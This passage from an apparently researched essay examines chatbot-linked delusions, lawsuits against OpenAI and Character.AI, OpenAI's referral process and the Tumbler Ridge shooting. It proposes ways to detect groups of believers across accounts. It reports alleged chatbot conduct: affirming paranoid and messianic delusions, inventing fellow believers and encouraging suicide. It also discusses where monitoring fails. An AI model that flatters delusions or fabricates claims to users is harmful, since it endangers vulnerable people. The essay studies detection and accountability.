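The most troubling account in NPR's report is that of James, from upstate New York. He concluded that ChatGPT was a living being in captivity, spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI, and kept the plan secret so that the company could not shut it down. He acted alone, and his friends knew only that he was excited about some project. He stopped when he read about Brooks in The New York Times, but he might have continued if he had first found a forum of people with the same plan.

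Brooks phoned government offices in the United States and Canada about security threats supposedly found by ChatGPT, much as Østergaard's patient contacted politicians. Pollak and some of his colleagues regularly receive manifestos by email. Most recipients presumably delete such messages without comparing their wording.

Relatives and users notice different things. In the Human Line reports, 84% of the relatives and other observers described isolation, against 31% of the users, and 60% described a loss of insight, against 22%. But 21% of the users said that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 1% of the observers, who seldom see the chats. Part of the difference must come from the questions, because the relatives' form includes one about isolation. Observers may also write mostly about the worst cases. Still, an investigator with only one of the two accounts would probably miss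 something important.

Accounts from the Human Line also reach the public through several channels, which makes them look more independent than they are. The project supplied the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, helped recruit people for the chat-log study, and puts members in touch with journalists. Brisson co-wrote the Morrin study, although the King's researchers did the coding. New members of the support group read each other's introductions, which helps them see that they were not chosen for a unique mission but may also lead them to retell their own stories in the group's terms. Accounts that people wrote before joining are better evidence of what the cases have in common.

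### How far to believe someone who has left

A former chatbot believer is even easier to dismiss than Deborah Layton Blakey was when she warned about Jonestown, because the believer may have a psychiatric diagnosis on file. The diagnosis deserves some weight. If Østergaard's patient had gone to the police during his mania, he would have reported an international movement that existed only in his chats. But after recovering, he could have been a good witness to what he typed, what the chatbot answered and which websites he visited. A diagnosis is a much better reason to check a claim before acting on it than to ignore it.

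A former believer's account is more credible when it embarrasses them. Brooks has said publicly, under his own name, that he thought he had received a message from aliens. People rarely invent stories that make them look this foolish, though they can sincerely misremember what happened.

A lawsuit makes an account somewhat less credible, because the person suing stands to gain from one version of events and lawyers choose which passages the public sees. Brooks is suing OpenAI and has also worked for the Human Line Project. But he gave his account to The New York Times in the summer of 2025, before he sued that November, so anyone who suspects him of tailoring it for the court can compare the two versions. Relatives may also have an interest in how the story is told. Eleven of the 185 reports mention a divorce and five the loss of custody of a child, and in a custody case a parent benefits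 from showing that the other is deluded.

Committed believers contradict the people who leave, as they did at Jonestown. Brooks gets about as many emails from people who insist he was never deluded and had made a real discovery as from people who recognise themselves in his story.

A transcript does the most to make an account credible. It dates from the episode itself, so it doesn't depend on anybody's memory. The BBC, for example, read logs in which chatbots told users that they were under surveillance. But a transcript can also contradict the person who brings it. In Ms. A's log, the chatbot assured her "You're not crazy" and talked of new tools for digital resurrection. She had also pressed it to "unlock" information about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy", and it had warned her that it could never replace him. Someone who saw only half of these messages would reach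 the wrong conclusion about who had led whom. A complete log, preferably with the saved memories and custom instructions that shaped the replies, is therefore much more useful than screenshots.

Even a complete log proves only what the user and the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot told the user that hundreds of others had joined the mission, it may have invented them. An investigator would have to find at least one of those people independently, for example by asking whether the user exchanged messages with them outside the chat.

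## What lawsuits against chatbot companies put on record

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose what its systems detected about a user, which relatives and doctors usually cannot find out. Even before that, lawyers often quote private chats and describe internal safety alerts in the complaint, the public document that opens a case in the United States. But a complaint is one side's account, and no court has tested it when it is filed.

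| Filed | Case | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot on the role-play service Character.AI drew Sewell Setzer, 14, into an intense relationship before his suicide |
| August 2025 | *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine, 16, to kill himself |
| November 2025 | Seven suits against OpenAI | Four people died by suicide, and three others, including Allan Brooks, became delusional |
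| December 2025 | *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT fed the paranoia of Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself |
| March 2026 | *Gavalas v. Google* | Google's Gemini led Jonathan Gavalas, 36, to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami airport before his suicide |
| April 2026 | *Doe v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT helped a man harass his former partner |
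| October 2026 | Eight states against OpenAI | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not |
| October 2026 | *Habib v. OpenAI* and other private suits | ChatGPT contributed to a 15-year-old's suicide and to two adults' psychosis, among other harms |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the state suits join one Florida filed in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. Some of the newest private cases don't involve delusion. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one from late October, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive.

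By 1 December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That figure excludes the state suits and federal cases.

In Garcia's case, Character Technologies argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output and that product liability law does not cover a service or ideas, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In an important early ruling in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was willing to treat the app's design as a product, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't establish what had happened to Setzer.

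### What the companies' systems allegedly recorded

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. No meaningful intervention followed, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) by Edelson PC, the parents' law firm. Edelson has an interest in the outcome, but it also has good reason to report the count correctly because OpenAI could check it against its own records. In its answer three months after the complaint, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got round its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. Both sets of claims could be true, since ChatGPT could have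 urged him to seek help that often without anyone at OpenAI looking at his account.

The plaintiff in the stalking case, who is suing as Jane Doe, alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her former partner for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named particular people. Doe also alleges that ChatGPT helped the man produce fake psychological reports about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she claims that OpenAI warned none of the people he had named. OpenAI replied in part that it had been improving ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations with help from mental health clinicians.

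If Doe's account is right, the software detected a warning sign and a person then dismissed it. The reviewer may have had a sensible reason, since someone asked whether a man is building a weapon of mass destruction could correctly answer no and restore his account without considering whether he was a danger to his former partner. The officers who closed Axel Rudakubana's Prevent case before the Southport murders made a similar mistake by giving too much weight to the absence of an ideology. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting also allege that OpenAI mishandled an alert, though OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the company disputes their account of its decisions.

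Much less is known about what OpenAI's systems recorded before Soelberg killed his mother in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that in the publicly available chats, ChatGPT agreed that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents. It also told him that he had "awakened" it. He does not discuss killing her or himself in any of those chats. His mother's estate said in its complaint that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. The missing chats might contain an explicit threat and an alert that OpenAI ignored. If they contain neither, even a careful reviewer would have had little reason to expect a murder.

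### What happens to the evidence after filing

A company has to answer such questions during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and can question the other's witnesses under oath. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These would show what the company knew about ChatGPT's faults and when. The documents go to the other side's lawyers, and the public normally sees them only if someone files them openly in court or uses them at trial.

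Judges often issue protective orders, which limit who may read confidential material and usually forbid using it outside the case. A lawyer who found a suspicious link between two users in that material might not be free to tell a researcher. Courts can also seal what the parties file. OpenAI submitted Raine's chat transcripts under seal and said it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. That is a reasonable way to treat a dead teenager's private conversations, but outsiders can't check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

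Joining cases together can delay disclosure. The order of 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped 12 suits together. Until a judge was assigned to manage them all, no party could file a motion to force the other side to hand over documents. OpenAI supported the arrangement, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Judge Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

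Joining the cases could eventually bring out more. The lawyers who asked for it expected to question at least 20 company employees and retrieve terabytes of records, which would be hard for one family to afford. The lead lawyers may also get access to the chat logs of dozens of users. But they weren't hired to look for a shared persona, and a protective order may prevent anyone else from looking for one.

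A settlement can end a lawsuit before any of this becomes public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. At a trial planned for that November, lawyers would have questioned company witnesses in public. Garcia had no obligation to go through a trial for researchers' benefit, but the public record of her case now consists mostly of allegations and legal arguments.

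Newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright have obtained an order for far more data than any of the families has. Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) describes an order to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, and Edelson PC (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered their production in January 2026. The sample could help show how often troubling conversations occur, but it covers December 2022 to November 2024, before the spiral personas became common. Anonymisation would also make it harder to follow one person across chats.

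### One victim and one product

A plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused the injury. Evidence that the victim belonged to a group of believers would usually weaken the case, because a defendant such as OpenAI could then blame the other members or another company's chatbot. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore has little reason to ask whether the client took a persona from a forum or passed one on. The defence has more reason to ask, but the answer might come out only in a deposition that the public never reads.

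Lawyers also have a legal incentive to make their clients' experiences sound alike. To persuade San Francisco Superior Court to join the first eight cases, the petitioners stressed that all of them involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. They attributed all five deaths to the same list of harms, including "AI-related delusional disorder". That list appears even in their summary of Raine's case, although Edelson PC describes his parents' complaint as being about dependence and suicidal thoughts, not delusion. The petition also gives one dead man's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. A researcher who coded these summaries would find a strikingly uniform illness, partly because of how the lawyers wrote them.

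The dates and the shared model fit the idea that one badly adjusted product affected many separate people. They are weak evidence against a following, because the lawyers weren't looking for one. Mariah Hill, who sued in October 2026, had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing her. Ms. A, the patient who thought she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, had a similar wish, but grief is common and they could easily have arrived at it independently. Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT told him he was Jesus and later spoke as Jesus itself. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reports that a welfare check saved his life after a suicide attempt. A man with a religious mission might have tried to recruit others, but Lines doesn't need to address that to win his case.

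State governments have more freedom to ask about groups. An attorney general suing over false advertising doesn't have to build the case around one victim, and can often demand records before suing. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI after allegations that the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting had used ChatGPT beforehand. So far, the states have focused on safety claims, children and data collection. The eight suits of October 2026 also share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix note, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

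### How far to trust the filings

The cases that reach court are unusually severe. Edelson PC works on contingency, and a firm that is paid only if its client wins will prefer cases with a death or serious injury and plenty of saved messages. If a following has bought weapons but hurt nobody, there is no obvious plaintiff. Lawsuits also come too late to help the person concerned, though they might still come early enough to find other people with the same persona. The Raines and Adams's estate each sued about four months after the deaths, and Mathias Habib's family sued almost six months after his.

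OpenAI's defences vary by case. In the suits before Schulman, it argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the strict rules for defective products. In litigation over the Florida State University shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked free speech there, and a victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

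The service argument and the free-speech argument could both succeed even if every alleged conversation took place, so a company could win without casting doubt on the warning signs in a complaint. The defense "We could not have known" is more useful to anyone studying detection because it is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on the internal alerts. A company would have difficulty sustaining that defense against Doe if a reviewer did read her former partner's chats.

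None of the filings can show how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. Even if OpenAI's software did flag 377 of Raine's messages, deciding whether that many flags should bring in a human reviewer would require knowing how many other users had as many and what happened to them. OpenAI could count those users from its records, but would often have no way of learning what happened to them after their conversations ended. More human review would also mean less privacy than some users will accept. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users proposed a class action alleging that outside contractors had read millions of private conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

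### What a public register could add

Even counting the cases is harder than it should be. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that the San Francisco court had joined 13 suits, while the written order lists 12. The court had left one out because it had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice. Tech Justice Law keeps a litigation tracker, but it also represents plaintiffs. A university or a court research office could run a more neutral register, with two people coding each filing separately and recording:

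- the chatbot, the model version and the dates of use
- any alert that the company's systems allegedly produced, its date, and what the company did
- the persona's name and any distinctive wording
- whether the user had contact with other believers, used someone else's prompt or tried to recruit anyone
- whether the quoted chats came from the family, the company or a public post
- the company's reply and the outcome of the case

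The wording could be especially useful for linking cases. Habib's father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a painting on which the boy had written about "the flourishing mind". Both words are ordinary in Greek philosophy, but a second case containing the whole sentence from the painting would be worth a phone call. Nobody currently has the job of noticing such a match. The register would have to restrict the longer passages to vetted researchers, since some could work as prompts that revive a persona.

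Coders would also need to distinguish "no contact with other believers" from "the filing does not mention any". Almost every current case would fall into the second category. Publishing that total might prompt lawyers and judges to ask about such contact.

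## What AI developers can see and when they tell the police

OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of danger, but the company reports very few users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a case gets from a flag to a referral:

1. Detection. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, models that sort messages into categories, and others compare hashes, short digital fingerprints of files, with those of known material.
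2. Human review. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context and considers the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
3. Ban. After a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account and any others it can link to the same user, and tries to stop that user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigation. A small number of cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat go to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
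5. Referral. If the risk to other people meets OpenAI's referral threshold, the company notifies the police.

The post doesn't list the structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much weight a named victim carries compared with, say, access to a gun.

OpenAI may also contact relatives. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if software and reviewers detect acute distress, though they can't read the conversations. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI also tells these parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April 2026 OpenAI was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Such notices could reach a family long before a case was serious enough for the police, but a committed believer might name another believer as their contact.

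### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account. According to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, but OpenAI banned the account.

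Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) officers had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns, most recently in the spring of 2025, according to the National Post's *What we have learned about the warning signs* (2026). They had repeatedly taken her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. On one visit they seized guns, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them.

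The police therefore knew about her mental health and the guns but not the chats. OpenAI had the chats but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't know about the police visits. A referral in June would have given one police force all of this information. It might not have saved anyone, since officers had already judged it acceptable to return the guns, but it would have given them a strong reason to visit again and ask where the guns were.

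Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users failed to detect. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name.

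The chats are not public, so nobody outside the case can judge whether the employees who wanted to call the police had the better argument. CJDC-TV's *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026) reports that the FBI told the RCMP about the two accounts on 15 February and that the RCMP applied on 6 March for a court order to obtain data on them. When British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in September, its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

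Who made the decision is also disputed. In thirty complaints filed that month, people who had been at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR, OPB's source, that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations did not influence such cases. The Wall Street Journal's account supports the claim that some staff wanted to call the police, but it doesn't identify the leaders who refused or give a political motive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. A coroner's inquest will also examine the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

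Nothing made public so far suggests that Van Rootselaar belonged to an AI-cultivated following. Her case was simpler, involving one person and an account that the software had flagged, and the information still didn't reach the police.

### How the referral threshold changed

In June 2025 OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had not told the police because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time.

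The threshold OpenAI published in April 2026 has almost the same wording: "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The more important change is that reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the revised protocol if it discovered the account today.

That is a significant admission, but it is a weak test of the new protocol because everyone now knows what the account's owner did. A better test would give reviewers a mix of old cases, including harmless ones, without telling them how any of them ended.

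According to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the attack. If it did, reviewing the accounts it had banned for violence under the old criteria could have brought this one up again in time. The letter mentions no such review, but in it OpenAI promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the settings of its automated systems.

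The word "imminent" is hard to apply to a group. Aum Shinrikyo spent years preparing, and for most of that time a reviewer reading one member's messages would have found no date for an attack and perhaps no intended victim. The revised criteria allow for a user who leaves out such details, but they would help less when the user doesn't know the details because another member is handling that part.

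### What the published numbers leave out

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so the estimate comes to about 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

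A following could go unnoticed in a total that large. Lopez's upper estimate for spiralism was 10,000 cases. Even if all of them had shown these signs in the same week, which is very unlikely, they would have made up less than 2% of the total.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals from July to September 2026, the only period for which there is a count. The count appeared on 30 October in the post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises. OpenAI made roughly one referral for every four million weekly users, based on the 2025 user figure.

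OpenAI's other published counts are easy to confuse with referrals. Those for the first half of 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Government requests for account details | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Government requests for content, such as chats | January–June 2026 | 146 |
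| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

The three kinds of government request come from officials who already have a person or account in mind, and the requests don't always succeed. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. A police officer with a hunch about a group therefore can't count on seeing its members' chats quickly.

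OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes both. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

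Going by those dates, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 or so from the third quarter. His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious gap, because investigators who see only one side of a conversation can misjudge who led whom, as we saw with Ms. A's log.

Rijo points out that the post doesn't say which countries received referrals, how many of those referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It also omits the number of false alarms and the number of people who hurt someone after reviewers had cleared them. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't specified which data. The most useful addition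 for anyone studying followings would be the number of referrals that involved more than one user.

### One user or an account cluster

Every stage of the violence review that OpenAI describes concerns a single user, as do the company's newer measures. OpenAI has tested summaries that carry safety-relevant context between conversations, and found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Under changes announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. These measures are sensible for someone like Van Rootselaar, but none of them involves checking whether other users have the same plan.

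OpenAI does ask that question when it investigates propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and ended with a ban on an account cluster, a group of accounts that investigators treat together because they appear connected. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and asked ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality. Investigators found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many promoted a supposed institute in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

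Another clue was that the website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, where an English speaker would have written "traffic-light coalition". None of the website's articles had come from ChatGPT, so the investigators could not have found this clue from chat logs alone.

| | Review for violence | Investigation of an influence operation |
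|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | A flagged conversation or account | Suspicious posts or accounts |
| What staff examine | One user's messages and behaviour over time | Several accounts and what they produced |
| Evidence from outside ChatGPT | None mentioned | Websites, channels and profiles on other platforms |
| Who loses access | The user, on all known accounts | The whole cluster |
| Who hears about it | Sometimes the police or a parent | The public |

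OpenAI may connect accounts in violence cases without saying so, and it would have reasons not to disclose it. But its published process includes no instruction for reviewers to do this, and a reviewer with a long queue will probably stop after settling one user's case.

### How a cluster investigation would work on a following

Imagine that a persona has persuaded three strangers to free it from a data centre. One asks ChatGPT about the building's layout, another about guards' shifts and a third about renting a van. None of them mentions violence, so a reviewer could reasonably dismiss each conversation. An investigation that could connect them might go like this:

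1. Start with a serious sign, such as a threat in a fourth member's chat or a warning from a relative. Take from it the persona's name and any long text that defines the persona.
2. Search other accounts for that text, including uploaded files, custom instructions and saved memories.
3. Set aside people who only tried the text out. Look for signs of joint work among the rest, such as a link to the same private server or requests that fit together.
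4. Search public forums for the same text and for a project that would explain the requests.
5. Assess the risk from the group as a whole, and if it meets the threshold, send the police one referral that explains the connection.

The search in the second step is difficult because people often edit their spores, and with an ordinary hash, changing even one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. A better method is to list every run of, say, eight consecutive words in each text and count the runs that two texts share. A lightly edited copy will share most of its runs with the original, while unrelated texts will share almost none. This method would also fail if a persona had worded its instructions differently for each stranger, and investigators would then have to rely on how the requests fit together.

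The last step matters because the members may live in different countries. Three separate referrals could go to three police forces, each receiving a slightly odd report about one person, much as police in different Japanese prefectures each held part of the evidence on Aum.

Influence operations are also easier to act against in some respects. Their operators lie about who they are, which gives OpenAI grounds to ban them whatever they write. Believers in a persona are mostly real customers who mean what they say, and sharing a mystical text with a stranger is not an offence. An influence operation also tends to have someone running it, whereas a popular spore could be on thousands of accounts whose owners have nothing else in common, and banning them all would punish people for a belief.

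### Finding patterns without reading every chat

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that goes some way towards finding groups while limiting how much staff read. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model writes a description of each group, and the system drops groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions first.

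Anthropic has already used the method to find one kind of coordination, a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, so the company removed the accounts. The removals suggest that staff can trace a group back to its members when they think safety requires it.

A small following would be much harder to detect. Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, but this could also hide a dozen people with one plan. Because it groups conversations by subject, it would probably put those people among thousands of others who like to talk about machine consciousness. Clio would be more useful for noticing that a new persona was spreading quickly than for finding the few believers who had become dangerous.

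Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic took a similar approach in January 2026, studying how conversations with Claude might disempower people by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. In about 1.5 million conversations, they found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one in 1,300 and for distorted actions in roughly one in 6,000. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, so a company that waits for complaints will hear about few of them. But the study measured conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether any of the users were working together.

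### Where no developer is looking

A developer can monitor only the models it runs itself. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer can't flag or review the chats, and there is no account to ban. A hosting company that runs such a model for customers might be able to see their chats, but the developer usually can't. Even a small model can be enough, since Lopez got spiralist behaviour from a Google model that runs on an ordinary laptop. The people most likely to switch to open-weight models are also the ones a developer would most want to watch, because someone who thinks OpenAI is imprisoning an AI friend has a reason to move that friend to a model OpenAI doesn't control.

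Moving to a rival's chatbot is easier still. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly catching malicious users who combined several firms' models. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Each company sees only part of such a project and sets its own threshold for calling the police. OpenAI failed to recognise Van Rootselaar when she returned to its own service, so a competitor probably wouldn't recognise someone OpenAI had banned. Ending chats and pausing accounts may make detection harder by sending users to a service where nobody knows their history.

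Much of the evidence is outside chatbot conversations. 404 Media reported in *Tumbler Ridge Shooter Created Mall Shooting Simulator in Roblox* that Van Rootselaar made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. Researchers quoted by CBS News traced her accounts back to 2019. She posted a photo of a gun in 2021, began writing about drugs and mental health problems around 2023, and joined a forum for videos of people dying about five months before the attack.

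If OpenAI's reviewers had searched for her public posts in June 2025, as its influence investigators might have done, they could have found her posts about the gun and her mental health. Those might have persuaded the company's leaders to call the police, though plenty of teenagers in rural Canada could have posted similar things. The forum account came too late to help, because finding it would have required watching her after the ban, which OpenAI had no obvious way or reason to do.

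### The privacy objection

A cluster investigation would expose people who had done nothing except save the same text that a suspect had saved. Many of them would have told the chatbot about their marriages, illnesses or grief, often because they had nobody else to tell. Searching for a persona's vocabulary can also become a search for a religious belief. Police attention can harm people even when officers behave well, particularly those who already believe the authorities are watching.

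OpenAI acknowledges much of this, telling the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit could cause. It also says that reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These protections make abuse by staff less likely, but they don't settle whether anyone should be reading a particular person's chats, and only OpenAI can check that its reviewers follow the rules. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people examining safety systems are the same people who make money from them. He wants companies to be legally required to report violent threats.

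Wider review could also make detection worse. Users who expect strangers to read their chats may stop mentioning violent thoughts, and then neither ChatGPT nor a reviewer could respond. Others would switch to an open-weight model.

A narrower search would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI could search for matching text only after a conversation had met its threshold for serious violence, and software could do the first comparison without showing anyone the chats. A person would then read the chats from a matching account only if it had another worrying sign. This would probably still miss the three strangers and their van, because a question about van hire isn't a worrying sign. To catch them, reviewers would have to read the chats of people when the only evidence against them was a shared text, and most of those people would be harmless.

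## How platforms disrupted QAnon and jihadist networks and shared what they knew

Social media companies have been removing whole networks of accounts for more than a decade, so they have long judged people partly by the texts, slogans and contacts they share. Most of the evidence comes from action against two networks, Islamic State and QAnon. Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used Twitter to recruit and to publish its videos. QAnon was a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts signed "Q", which began in October 2017 and claimed that Donald Trump was waging a secret war on a ring of child-abusing elites. QAnon is the closer parallel to an AI-cultivated following because nobody could identify its author and many people interpreted the posts for one another, whereas Islamic State had commanders and a media office.

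### Finding the accounts

J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan counted Islamic State's supporters on Twitter for a census that the Brookings Institution published in March 2015. They started with a few hundred known supporters' accounts and collected the accounts those supporters followed. They didn't collect followers, because people don't choose who follows them and a prominent jihadist's followers would have included journalists and spies. Berger and Morgan then classified thousands of accounts by hand and trained software to sort the rest. They estimated that supporters had used at least 46,000 accounts between September and December 2014. Between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts, posting in bursts, were responsible for much of the group's success on Twitter.

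Twitter had suspended at least 1,000 of the supporters' accounts in those four months. From August 2015 to June 2017 it suspended 935,897 accounts for promoting terrorism. At first it depended heavily on reports from users, from volunteers who published lists of jihadist accounts, and from police units such as the one Europol, the EU's police agency, set up in July 2015 to flag propaganda. By mid-2016 Twitter's own spam-fighting tools were finding about a third of the accounts it suspended. In the first half of 2017 its internal efforts found 95%, and it suspended three quarters of the accounts before they had posted anything. Software can't detect a belief in an account that has never posted, so Twitter's tools must have relied on other evidence, such as signs that a banned user was signing up again.

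Companies found QAnon accounts in similar ways, since followers used recognisable hashtags, above all #WWG1WGA ("where we go one, we go all"), and linked to the same few websites that collected Q's posts. Twitter said in July 2020 that it was acting against users who coordinated abuse of particular victims, ran several accounts at once or tried to get round an earlier ban. That August, NBC News reported that an internal Facebook inquiry had found thousands of QAnon groups and pages. A sample of these had more than three million members and followers in total, though nobody knew how many people had joined several. Journalists and independent researchers had already been publishing names and numbers for years.

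| Date | Platform | Action against QAnon |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Reddit | Banned the main QAnon forum, which had about 70,000 subscribers |
| 21 July 2020 | Twitter | Announced the removal of more than 7,000 accounts and limits on the reach of about 150,000 others |
| 19 August 2020 | Facebook | Removed more than 790 groups, 100 pages and 1,500 adverts, and restricted about 1,950 other groups |
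| 6 October 2020 | Facebook | Banned all groups, pages and Instagram accounts representing QAnon, whether or not they discussed violence |
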